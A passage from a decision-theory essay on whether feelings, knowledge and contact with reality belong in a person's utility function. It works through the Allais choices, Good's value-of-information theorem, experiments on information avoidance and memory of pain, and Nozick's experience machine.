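With Hospital A, she expects 8 points from his health. A cure is a surprise of +2, which adds 1 point of elation, and a failure is a surprise of −8, which adds 4 points of dismay. Her feelings average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. For Hospital B the surprises are +5 and −5, and her feelings again average zero. Once the model includes dismay as well as elation, her feelings about the result don't affect which hospital she should choose.

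Kimball and Willis prove that putting elation from news into a person's utility function leaves all her preferences unchanged if her expectations are accurate on average, the elation is a linear function of the news, and each point of news adds less than one point of elation in total. Her future surprises average zero whatever she plans, and her past ones are fixed. Choosing a better option may give her a lift now, but the lift is proportional to how much better the option is, so it can't change how she ranks her options.

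She can't get round this by asking the hospital to ring only with good news, because she would start to take each hour without a call as bad news.

A fixed 4 points would be right for the gladness she gets from weekly suppers with her friend if he recovers, because that gladness doesn't depend on how surprised she was that he lived. In the model, it is part of baseline mood, which is a term like any other.

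The last row of the table drops the assumption that elation is linear. Kimball and Willis suggest that people may take longer to process bad news than equally large good news. A risk of dismay then outweighs an equal chance of elation, and her feelings can change which option is better. They can also make her choices between gambles look inconsistent to someone who records only the cures or the money.

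### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles that seem to show this. We can present each gamble as a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| R | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| S | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought that a sensible person could choose P over Q and S over R. Kahneman and Tversky's problems with $2,400 and $2,500 have the same structure, and most people made the corresponding choices. But Allais, as Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox*, was writing about "the rational man" and not the "real man".

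As with those problems, no expectational utility function fits both choices if outcomes contain only money. Choosing P over Q requires 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and choosing S over R requires the opposite inequality.

Allais defended the choices by pointing to ball 11, which has a 1% chance of being drawn. In Q, it is the only ball that pays nothing. In S, 89 other balls also pay nothing, so one more makes little difference to how the gamble feels. This suggests that getting nothing is not the same outcome in both gambles. Someone who draws ball 11 after choosing Q has lost a fortune she was 99% sure of, while someone who gets nothing after choosing S expected that result.

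Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 10 and 12, and that getting nothing from Q has a utility of −15, including the disappointment. The expected utilities are shown below, along with the results of a different treatment that subtracts 1 point whenever someone wins less than the average prize of the gamble she chose.

| | Money only | Disappointment only for ball 11 in Q | Disappointment wherever the prize is below average |
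|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 10.1 | 9.95 | 9.2 |
| R | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| S | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Both treatments of disappointment give Allais's answers. In the middle column, the person maximises expected utility, and she looked inconsistent only because we had left out part of the outcome. But the disappointment has to be severe, because its chance is only 1%. With these utilities, the utility of getting nothing from Q must be below −10, so the disappointment must lower her utility by more than 100 million francs would raise it.

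Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object to adding a feeling in just one place. Someone who chooses S and gets nothing may also be disappointed, and so may someone who chooses Q and wins 100 million when she could have won 500 million. The last column addresses this objection crudely, since it treats winning 100 million as just as disappointing as winning nothing. A more natural assumption, based on a theory by David Bell, is that disappointment depends on how far the prize falls short of the gamble's average, which is 139 million for Q, 11 million for R and 50 million for S. If disappointment is proportional to the shortfall, only a very narrow range of weights gives both of Allais's answers, and if it grows with the square of the shortfall, no weight gives both. So disappointment can explain the choices only if it takes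 a particular form, and we would need separate evidence that it does.

Baccelli and Mongin also think that redescribing the outcomes makes the theory too easy to protect. Many philosophers discuss the Allais choices in terms of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that if two gambles give the same prize on balls 12–100, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that prize is. P and Q both give 100 there, and R and S both give 0, so anyone who prefers P to Q should prefer R to S. But if ball 11 brings crushing disappointment in Q and only the lack of a prize in S, the two pairs also differ on ball 11, and the principle no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin would like a principle that implies Allais's answers, instead of one that merely doesn't rule them out.

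This is a fair demand on an explanation of the choices, but less fair on someone who is only defending the chooser against a charge of inconsistency. She was accused of violating the principle, and if it doesn't apply to her choices, she hasn't violated it.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, raise a more direct problem by splitting the gambles into two stages. Both Q and S can begin with an 11% chance of reaching a second draw, which gives 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. A person who misses the second draw gets 100 million with Q and nothing with S. The second draw is the same in both gambles, so Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why losing it should disappoint her in one and not the other. This is convincing if people judge their luck only from the latest stage, but someone who began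 with a 99% chance of winning at least 100 million might well feel worse about ending up with nothing than someone who began with a 10% chance of winning anything.

### When two outcomes count as different

If disappointment can make one outcome count as two, it may seem that anything could. Baccelli and Mongin quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who complained in 1968 that with this flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on how we interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it.

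Suppose Mr S, who ranks three academic posts in a circle, says that being an assistant professor after turning down an associate professorship is a different outcome from being one after turning down a full professorship. There are then more than three outcomes, and we can put them in a consistent order. The problem is that he could escape every charge of inconsistency in the same way.

Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different if and only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is clearly rational to prefer getting nothing to getting nothing and feeling crushed, so the person in Allais's example may distinguish them. If Mr S can't give any reason to care which post he turned down, the assistant post is a single outcome and his preferences really are circular.

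This rule gives the theory some content, but it makes consistency depend on which preferences are reasonable. Broome accepts that because he thinks transitivity would otherwise be empty. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* disputes this conclusion on the grounds that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a choice captures everything relevant to the person making it.

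James Dreier has a different objection, which Baccelli and Mongin endorse. A reason can justify a person's choices without being her reason for making them. For example, disappointment might justify choosing P and S even if the woman who chose them never thought about it and simply muddled the percentages. Dreier would ask whether she herself distinguishes the two outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin also prefer this approach, but doubt that it works for the Allais choices, since she may not understand the theorist's table.

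Suppose someone chose P over Q, and we think she did so to avoid disappointment. We could ask her to choose again, this time supposing that she will forget the odds before the draw and learn only what she has won. If fear of disappointment was her reason for choosing P, she should now find Q more attractive than she did before. If she still insists on P, that fear probably doesn't explain her choice. We can therefore test the claim that disappointment is a term in her utility function, provided that we say in advance which feelings count and what they depend on. Broome's rule is still a useful check on which feelings are worth proposing.

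### Feelings that depend on the gamble

Even a reasonable and well-tested feeling can create a problem for the mathematics. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes Savage's 1954 theory in terms of states of the world, consequences, and acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state. In the urn example, the states are the balls and Q is an act. Savage assumes that a person has preferences over all possible acts, so any consequence can be paired with any state. The possible acts include constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state.

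Now suppose one of the consequences is "getting nothing, and being disappointed after a 99% chance of a fortune". Savage's theory requires the person to rank an act that has this consequence whichever ball is drawn. Such an act could not exist, because if every ball gives nothing, she never had a chance of a fortune and can't be disappointed at losing it. We could deceive her about the urn, but then her disappointment would rest on a false belief, which is a different consequence.

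The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has the same difficulty, because it assumes that a person can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives this disappointment for certain. It is also unclear how to measure the −15 in the example above. The method used for the week in Lisbon requires an outcome that can happen for certain, and this disappointment can't. Offering it as a prize in another gamble would change the odds, and that would change the feeling.

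Theorists have several ways to avoid this problem. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu (2018) get essentially Savage's result while assuming only two distinct constant acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. These could be two sums of money, so we no longer have to assume an act that guarantees disappointment. But any theory that lets us build new acts from pieces of old ones may still put disappointment into a gamble where it makes no sense.

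Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, makes a bigger change. It assigns values directly to propositions, such as "she chooses Q, draws ball 11 and is disappointed", instead of separating states, consequences and acts. If two propositions can't both be true, the value of "one or the other" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody has to rank a disappointment apart from the gamble that caused it. But as Mongin and Baccelli point out, a person's preferences usually determine her probabilities and utilities less exactly than in Savage's theory.

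Theories of regret and disappointment leave feelings out of the outcomes and instead change the rule for evaluating gambles. Mongin and Baccelli favour this approach and call it "utterly unpractical" to develop such theories with a utility function defined on combinations of money and regret. Schwarz prefers to keep the simple rule of expected utility and restrict the utility function, though he accepts that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. His approach is better for recording what a person values, because it includes both money and her disappointment among the things she cares about.

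These difficulties arise only for feelings that depend on the gamble. A good mood after a night's sleep can accompany a win, a loss or a guaranteed prize, so Savage's theory can treat it like money or a friend's health.

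## Valuing knowledge for its own sake

The futurist Greg Stock once argued that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes telling Stock afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be true and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

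The two men agreed about how the pill might feel, but Yudkowsky gives a discovery its full value only if someone has really discovered something and someone takes joy in it. He would value the joy alone less, and he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. As a rough model, let j be the joy, d be 1 for a real discovery and 0 for the pill, and U = j + 3dj. A discovery that brings 4 units of joy scores 16, and a pill that brings 9 units scores 9. With U = dj, the pill would score 0 however much joy it brought. Parfit's suggestion about knowledge and enjoyment had the same form, but he was describing what is good for a person, whereas Yudkowsky is describing what he wants the future to contain.

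Yudkowsky rejects the pill even though he grants that it may be more fun, which seems to answer the objection that he has mistaken a tool for a goal. A critic might compare him to a patient who refuses antibiotics to keep her body natural, but she probably believes that a natural body will be healthier and might change her mind if she learned otherwise. His case does need to be limited to discoveries with no practical use, such as a fact about a distant galaxy, because a hedonist who counts everyone's pleasure would also refuse the pill if it kept scientists from finding cures.

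People who say they want to know something may want the truth for its own sake, or only as a means to something else. Suppose a man's brother disappeared at sea thirty years ago, and the man says he wants to know what happened. He may just want to stop wondering, in which case a convincing forged letter would do. Or he may want to sell his brother's house, in which case he needs a court to declare his brother dead, whether or not the court is right. He values knowing for its own sake if he would refuse the forged letter even though he could never detect the forgery, and would still want to know after the house was sold.

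Knowing is a state of the man, but it also depends on the facts. Suppose he gets a letter in which a shipmate claims to have seen the brother drown. If the shipmate did see it, the man now knows what happened. If the shipmate is lying and the brother is living in Chile, the man only thinks he knows, although everything may feel the same to him. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, still count knowing as a mental state. On their view, a man who wants to know wants to be in a certain mental state, so one could value knowledge and still hold that only mental states matter. But a perception-determined utility function cannot depend on whether he knows, because it must give the same utility to any two outcomes that feel the same to him.

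### What information is worth to someone who only wants to use it

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, why should we use the second when we bet? The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, which Torsell (2024) reconstructs in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

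Good considers someone who can choose an action now or first make an observation that costs nothing. Let k stand for the possible results of the observation, and let EU(a | k) be the expected utility of action a given result k. If she chooses now, the best she can do is

max over a of Σ P(k) EU(a | k).

If she looks first, she can choose the best action for each result, which gives her

Σ P(k) [max over a of EU(a | k)].

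The second quantity is never smaller, because she can always choose the same action whatever she sees. It is larger unless one action is best for every possible result. Free information therefore never lowers her expected utility.

Others had reached similar results before Good. Frank Ramsey proved one in a note unpublished in his lifetime, Leonard Savage published a proof in 1954, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good's theorem assumes that the person becomes certain of what she has observed. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to evidence that leaves her less than certain.

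Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of having an illness. Treatment has side effects and gives her a utility of 6 whether or not she is ill. Without treatment, she gets 10 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill. A perfect, free test is available.

| Plan | If healthy (70%) | If ill (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no treatment | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| No test, treatment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Test, then treatment only if ill | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |

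Without the test, her best choice is to go untreated, which has an expected utility of 7. The test raises this to 8.8. The gain of 1.8 comes entirely from the 30% of cases in which she is ill and gets 6 instead of 0.

A less accurate test is worth less. If it gives the right result 80% of the time, whether or not she is ill, it adds 0.88. If it is right only 60% of the time, it adds nothing, because even after a positive result she would do slightly better without treatment.

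Good's theorem gives no value to information that cannot change what a person does. Once the man has sold his brother's house, the truth about the shipwreck has no value to him by this measure. The theorem covers only the instrumental value of knowledge, and it assumes that people care about what they know only because they can use it.

### When knowing hurts

Now suppose that learning she is ill would fill the woman with dread, which would lower her utility by 7. There is a 30% chance of this, so the expected loss is 2.1, which is more than the 1.8 she gains from better treatment. The expected utility of taking the test is now 6.7, and that of not taking it is still 7, so her preferences are consistent if she refuses.

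As long as she would go untreated without a test, she should refuse it if the dread would take away more than the 6 points that treatment would save her, however likely the illness is. The test helps her in exactly the cases in which it fills her with dread, so a higher chance of illness raises the expected gain and the expected loss in proportion. If the chance were 10%, for example, she would gain 0.6 from the test and lose 0.7, so she should still refuse.

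Good's proof doesn't apply to her because it assumes that the value of an action in a given state of the world does not depend on what the person has learned. Schwarz gives another example in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and can first find out who the novel's villain is. She prefers the novel for its suspense, so she would rather not be told. She would enjoy it equally whether the villain is the butler or the vicar, as long as she doesn't know which.

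One could defend the theorem by saying that this information isn't free, since it spoils the novel for the reader and causes the patient dread. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but then information is free only if the person doesn't mind knowing it. The theorem no longer shows that the patient ought to take the test, because whether the test is free depends on how much she would mind the result.

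Some of Schwarz's other counterexamples don't involve feelings. Suppose a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that a man would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she predicted that he wouldn't. He thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If he looks, he will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which by his present estimate is worth 50 cents. So if he judges his options by what they cause, he should not look, even if he would quite like to know whether it is raining. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Séamus Bradley and Katie Steele show that the theorem can also fail for people whose probabilities are imprecise. So people who refuse free information aren't always avoiding upsetting news.

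### Curiosity and dread as the shape of a curve

Economists have a general way to describe people who care about what they believe as well as what happens. Suppose someone will toss a coin to decide how much a woman can spend next year, and she can't do anything about it in the meantime. Standard expected utility theory gives the same value to a toss today and a toss in December, because the prizes and the odds are the same. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for people who prefer one date to the other. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) call this a "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution, and distinguish it from the practical advantage of learning one's income early enough to plan.

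Andrew Caplin and John Leahy went further in 2001 with a theory they called psychological expected utility. As Leahy (2017) summarises it, people get utility from outcomes and also from their beliefs (belief-based utility), through feelings such as fear, suspense, hopefulness and anxiety.

In a simple model, let p be the woman's probability that she is ill, and let φ(p) be how good or bad it is to live with that belief. A perfect test will move her belief to 1 with probability p and to 0 with probability 1 − p. The effect of the test on her feelings is therefore

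pφ(1) + (1 − p)φ(0) − φ(p).

Her average belief after the test is the same as her belief before it, so if φ is a straight line, the effect is zero. This resembles the earlier hospital example, where feelings proportional to the news made no difference to the choice. She gains from finding out if φ is convex (its graph bends upwards) and loses if φ is concave (its graph bends downwards).

In each row of the table below, being certain she is ill lowers her utility by 7, and being certain she is healthy does not lower it at all. The rows differ only in how bad it is to be unsure.

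| Feelings at probability p | Her feelings now (p = 0.3) | Average after the test | Effect on her feelings | Effect including better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread only if certain | 0 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| −7p² | −0.63 | −2.1 | −1.47 | +0.33 |
| −7p | −2.1 | −2.1 | 0 | +1.8 |
| −7√p | −3.83 | −2.1 | +1.73 | +3.53 |

The woman in the first row is the one who refused the test. The woman in the second row can easily put a small risk out of her mind. She would rather not know, but she takes the test because the treatment is worth it. Even a slight suspicion keeps the woman in the last row awake, and she would want the test even if there were no treatment. All four women would feel equally bad about a diagnosis, so we can't tell whether someone will avoid a test just from how much she fears the disease. We also need to know how well she copes with uncertainty.

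This theory explains some cases of curiosity, but it does not yet explain a desire for the truth. Like the man who would be content with a forged letter, the woman in the last row wants to be certain, and a false result would relieve her as much as a true one if she believed it.

### Paying to know and paying not to know

In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) tested whether people care about information they cannot use. Each of 194 participants, mostly students, found two sealed envelopes at their desk. One had a 1 in 10 chance of containing $10, and the other a 1 in 10 chance of containing $100. Participants could keep the envelopes, but by default they had to wait 20 to 40 minutes to open them. In one question, they chose between 75 cents and 25 cents plus permission to open a particular envelope at once. In another, they chose between 75 cents with the envelope opened at once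 and 25 cents with the wait. The computer picked one of six such questions to count, so participants had a reason to answer each honestly.

| | Gave up 50 cents to open it early | Gave up 50 cents to wait |
|---|---|---|
| $10 envelope | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| $100 envelope | 42.8% | 24.7% |

Opening an envelope early could not change what was in it or help anyone decide anything, so by Good's measure the information was worth nothing. The small envelope contained $1 on average, yet more than half the participants gave up 50 cents either to open it early or to delay opening it. More people paid for early news when the prize was larger, which fits the researchers' theory that people are more curious when they have more to look forward to.

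The people who paid to wait may have enjoyed hoping. In *Let Me Dream On*, Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden propose that people buy lottery tickets partly for the hope they feel before the draw, and so may prefer a later draw.

Ganguly and Tasoff worried that some participants had doubted the $100 prize or suspected the computer of cheating, so they repeated the experiment with 99 people, taping real banknotes to the desks and letting participants shake dice inside closed boxes. This time only 13% paid to learn early about either prize, even though the researchers now counted anyone who gave up as little as 5 cents. In total, 34% paid to hear early or late, compared with 83% in the original experiment. When people had to choose which prize to hear about first, 18% gave up money to hear about the $100 and 10% to hear about the $10. The researchers suspect that having an experimenter close by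 made people more frugal. That is plausible, but it means that mild embarrassment may be enough to suppress people's willingness to pay for useless news. The experiments show that some people have this preference, but not how common it is.

The other main experiment offered the original 194 participants a test for herpes. They read about two types of the virus, HSV-1, which usually causes cold sores, and HSV-2, which usually causes genital herpes. Ganguly told Connecticut Public (2014) that the pictures of HSV-2 were "guaranteed to kind of make them really not want to have the disease". Each participant then had about a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen to give a blood sample. Anyone chosen who had declined the test would still give blood, and the laboratory would discard the sample, so a fear of needles could not explain their choice. The researchers would not see the results, and anyone who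 tested positive would get free counselling.

To avoid a test, participants had to accept $1 without it instead of $11 with it. 'No test' was the choice of 6.7% for HSV-1 and 11.9% for HSV-2. More people gave up $10 to get a test, 22.7% for HSV-1 and 25.3% for HSV-2. *Fantasy and Dread* states in its abstract that people were three times more likely to avoid the HSV-2 test than the HSV-1 test, but its main analysis uses only those who did the herpes experiment before the envelopes. In the full sample, about 23 people avoided the HSV-2 test and 13 avoided the HSV-1 test, which is less than a twofold difference.

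The herpes result was useful, unlike the news about the envelopes. Herpes has no cure, but *Testing for COVID-19* (Thunström et al., 2020) points out that knowing about the infection helps people adjust their behaviour. Antiviral drugs can also make a carrier less likely to infect a partner. The paper cites studies in which people at risk of breast cancer, Alzheimer's disease, HIV and Huntington's disease also chose not to know.

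The students' explanations partly support the idea that they were avoiding dread. Ganguly and Tasoff later asked 25 of those who had paid to avoid a test whether they would like to know if they had herpes. Ten said no, and nine of them gave stress or anxiety as a reason. Half of the ten also worried that other people would find out, which is a practical reason for avoiding a test rather than a belief-based one. The other 15 said they would like to know, even though they had paid $10 not to. Some may have misread the choices or given the answer that sounded responsible.

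A third experiment gives less support to the idea that people avoid testing more when a disease is worse. In it, 236 people imagined being at risk of two forms of an invented disease. They feared one form much more, rating their fear at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the other. But 58% would have sought a test for either form, and 15% would have avoided the test for the more frightening form, compared with 16% for the other. People may be braver about invented diseases than real ones, but the curves in the table above also allow for this result, since someone can fear a disease intensely and find uncertainty about it even worse.

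None of these experiments offered people a convincing false answer, so they do not show whether someone who pays to open an envelope wants the truth or only wants the suspense to end.

### Remembering pain

Memories can also be valuable for how they feel or for what they let us know about our own lives. A painful memory separates the two, because it is unpleasant to have but still lets the person know something true. In *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (2025), Shardlow, Lee and colleagues asked people to imagine having a brain disease with two forms, each with a treatment that works perfectly. One form requires an hour of intensely painful treatment, which the patient remembers from the next day on. The other requires ten hours of equally painful treatment, which the patient never remembers.

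If we add up experienced utility as Kahneman and his co-authors propose, forgotten pain counts as much as remembered pain. At −8 an hour, the long treatment comes to −80 and the short one to −8. The long treatment could be better only if remembering the short one added more than 72 units of misery, for example by making someone feel slightly worse (−1) for over 72 waking hours.

In the first experiment, with 325 adults, some participants imagined that they had already had the treatment but couldn't yet remember which one, while others imagined that it was still to come. About 34% of the first group preferred the ten forgotten hours, compared with only about 12% of the second. How much people would give up to avoid a bad memory therefore depends on whether they still have to go through the pain. A utility function with a single weight for memory wouldn't capture this difference.

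The second experiment asked 89 adults which past treatment they would hope to learn they had had. Of these, 47% chose the remembered hour, 33% chose the ten forgotten hours, and 20% had no preference. The researchers then asked those who preferred the remembered treatment how long it would have to last before they changed their minds. About a quarter said they would never switch, even if the remembered treatment lasted ten hours, the same as the forgotten one. They would accept an unpleasant memory on top of the same amount of pain, so they must have seen something good in remembering.

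That is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that people value knowledge for its own sake, but it rests on about ten people and an imaginary disease. Shardlow and colleagues add that people might want their memories for practical reasons, such as distrust of whoever controls the amnesia or a wish to be able to explain to others what happened to them. When asked for their main reason, six of the 42 people who preferred the remembered hour said they would rather not forget parts of their lives, even bad ones. Ten of the 29 who preferred the forgotten hours said that if they couldn't remember the pain, in some sense it hadn't happened to them.

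The study did not test memories of pleasure, but Shardlow and colleagues cite earlier experiments that did. People gave up money to recall happy events instead of neutral ones, and passed up pleasant experiences to protect happy memories they already had. They may have wanted only the pleasure of remembering, which a false memory could also provide.

### Whether it pays to deceive oneself

If beliefs can make a person's life better or worse, it may seem that she should choose pleasant ones. Leahy defines wishful thinking as choosing to believe what you would like to be true. He notes that a model of it must include a reason for people to care about more than the accuracy of their beliefs, and a limit on which beliefs they choose. As evidence that people think wishfully, he cites experiments by Balcetis and Dunning, who argue that monetary rewards influence how people perceive ambiguous information.

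In the best-known model, which Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker published in 2005, false beliefs are limited because they lead to bad decisions. A person holds the beliefs that would give her the highest average wellbeing, including the pleasure or dread of looking ahead, with the average calculated using the true probabilities. She then acts on those beliefs as if they were correct.

Suppose there is no test, the woman's true chance of being ill is 50%, and her dread is proportional to how likely she thinks she is to be ill. The utilities of treatment are the same as before, so she will choose treatment if she believes her chance of being ill is above 40%.

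| Chance she believes | Treatment? | Expected utility before dread | Total if certainty of illness costs 1 | Total if certainty of illness costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | Yes | 6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 41% | Yes | 6 | 5.59 | 3.13 |
| 0% | No | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In both cases she does better with a belief of 41% than with the correct one, because it reduces her dread without changing her decision. This is the main idea behind Brunnermeier and Parker's result that some optimism usually makes a person better off. A slightly optimistic belief makes the future look better immediately, and it changes her decision only if the options were nearly equal in value. If her dread is strong enough, she does best to convince herself that she is perfectly healthy, even though she then goes without a treatment she should have had.

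People can't usually choose their beliefs like this, and a woman who remembers deciding to be optimistic may find it hard to stay optimistic. But these obstacles are practical, and if her utility function includes only her health and comfort, she should accept a safe drug that would produce the belief. The worry about self-deception is therefore correct for someone who cares about beliefs only for how they feel.

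It doesn't apply in the same way to someone who cares whether her beliefs are true. Let b be her probability that she is ill, and let s be 1 if she is ill and 0 if she isn't. We can measure the accuracy of her belief by

1 − (b − s)².

Her accuracy is 1 if she is certain and right, and 0 if she is certain and wrong. Suppose her evidence supports a 30% chance of illness. If she believes 30%, her expected accuracy is 1 − 0.3(0.7)² − 0.7(0.3)² = 0.79. If she persuades herself that the chance is zero, it falls to 0.7. The belief her evidence supports gives her the highest expected accuracy, so she can't raise it by deceiving herself. A perfect test raises her accuracy to 1 whatever the result, so this term always gives her a reason to find out.

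Suppose the woman who dreads only certainty gives accuracy a weight of k. She now has another option, which is to have the test, get a single injection if she is ill, and then take a pill that makes her believe she was never ill. The pill spares her the dread without affecting her treatment.

| Plan | Utility | k = 0 | k = 2 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 7 + 0.79k | 7 | 8.58 | 13.32 |
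| Test, no pill | 6.7 + k | 6.7 | 8.7 | 14.7 |
| Test, and the pill if ill | 8.8 + 0.7k | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |

If she gives accuracy no weight, she prefers the pill to everything else and would refuse the test if there were no pill. With a weight of 2, she would take the test even without the pill, but would still take the pill if she could. She would choose to live with the dread only if the weight were above 7. So someone can consistently value the truth for its own sake and choose a comforting falsehood when the truth is painful enough.

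Her comfort depends only on what she will believe, but the accuracy of her belief also depends on the facts. She can therefore treat the fact that her belief would be false as a reason against taking the pill, just as the mother could prefer a real operation for her son to a drug that would make him seem well.

A wish for accurate beliefs can still go wrong. A man who is sure that his sister's café will fail could make his belief more accurate by scaring off her customers. Caring about his sister should normally stop him, but he would also be changing the facts to fit his belief, whereas wanting to know ordinarily means wanting one's beliefs to fit the facts. He could also collect accurate beliefs easily by memorising the telephone directory. Knowing telephone numbers would do little for the man whose brother disappeared, because he wants the answer to one particular question. A utility function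 that represents his values would have to give that question its own weight.

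## Whether people care about things they will never experience

If a man would turn down an undetectable forgery about his lost brother, he cares about something he will never experience. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick extended the question to a whole life by imagining an "experience machine" that could give a person any experience she wanted. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, while it seemed to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences, but in the tank she would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so she would not need to worry about abandoning anyone. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in.

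Nozick's later version of the experience machine, in *The Examined Life* (1989), is a cleaner test of whether people care about more than their own experiences. The choice is for the rest of one's life, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and a random device can supply surprises. The length of the stay matters because someone who cares only about pleasure could still refuse the 1974 version, which lets people out every two years. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that when the philosopher Dan Weijers tested that version, 9% of those who refused said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

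### From refusing the machine to a theory of welfare

For decades most philosophers took the case to refute hedonism, and it would count equally against any other mental-state theory. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, finds a simple line of reasoning behind this. People would not abandon their commitments for better mental states, so they value more than their mental states, so there is more to their welfare than their mental states. With the missing assumptions added, the argument is:

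1. A person would have better experiences in the machine than outside it.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even if they fully accepted the story.
3. So most people care about something besides their own experiences.
4. What they care about in this way is also good for them.
5. So a person's welfare depends on something besides her experiences.

If most people care about something besides their own experiences, then no utility function that depends only on what they perceive can represent their preferences. Their preferences support a conclusion about their welfare only if the things they care about are also good for them.

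Kawall thinks nothing in the story supports this assumption. He describes a stamp collector who treasures his stamps and badly wants to complete his collection. The hobby may still benefit him only through his mind, by giving him pleasure, patience and something to aim for. Similarly, a hedonist can accept that a poet wants to write poems and not merely to feel as if he were writing them. The hedonist only has to deny that the poems benefit him other than through his mental states.

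What we value can also conflict with our own good. A scientist may give up many pleasant experiences to find out the truth, and a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Kawall rejects the idea that the soldier benefits by achieving something he values. He argues that we admire the soldier for giving up his own good, and that the act would have been merely prudent if it had been good for him. People who refuse the experience machine may be making a smaller sacrifice of the same kind.

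The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more careful version of the argument, in which the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that reality is valuable. This version avoids inferring directly that what people value is valuable, but it doesn't answer Kawall, because contact with reality could be valuable, and people could be right to care about it, without it being good for the person who has it. His reply is consistent with hedonism about welfare, but it requires accepting that people's preferences extend beyond their experiences.

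### Whether people just prefer what they have

Hedonists have also questioned whether the refusals show even that much. In Weijers's test of the 1974 version, 84% of participants refused the machine, but about a third of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as that the machine might break down. Guido Löhr found similar failures of imagination among 39% of the laypeople and 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, so training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much.

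The explanation that has received the most attention is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance. Someone might refuse the machine because of the same bias, without caring about reality at all.

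To test this, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story. Students imagined learning that they had been living in a machine by mistake. In the story as quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), they could stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to their real lives. The versions described different real lives, and 24 students read each one. Almost all chose the machine when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half did when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

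The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed case, and treats this as strong evidence of status quo bias. But the figure fits the prison version, and wanting to stay out of prison is weak evidence of that bias. The Monaco result is more interesting, because many students turned down a life that was real and apparently wonderful. The sample was small, though, so the share of a larger group who would choose Monaco could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

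Rowland objected in 2017 that De Brigard's cases don't remove status quo bias but make it favour the machine. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let g be how much better the machine feels than the alternative, r the value a woman places on living in the real world, and s the extra weight she gives to the life she already has. If she is outside, she refuses to enter when

r + s > g.

If she is already inside, she refuses to leave when

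g + s > r.

Suppose g = 4, r = 3 and s = 2. She refuses to enter, by 5 to 4, and refuses to leave, by 6 to 3. She would also refuse both times if she placed no value on reality (r = 0) but was more attached to her present life (s = 5). So if someone refuses both times, we can infer that she favours the life she has, but not that she is indifferent to reality.

Weijers tried to reduce s to zero instead of reversing its direction. He compared four versions of the choice and reported the differences between them in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). The middle two figures in the table below come from adding those differences to the first figure.

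| Version of the choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 story | 16% |
| A choice for oneself, with fewer distractions in the story | about 32% |
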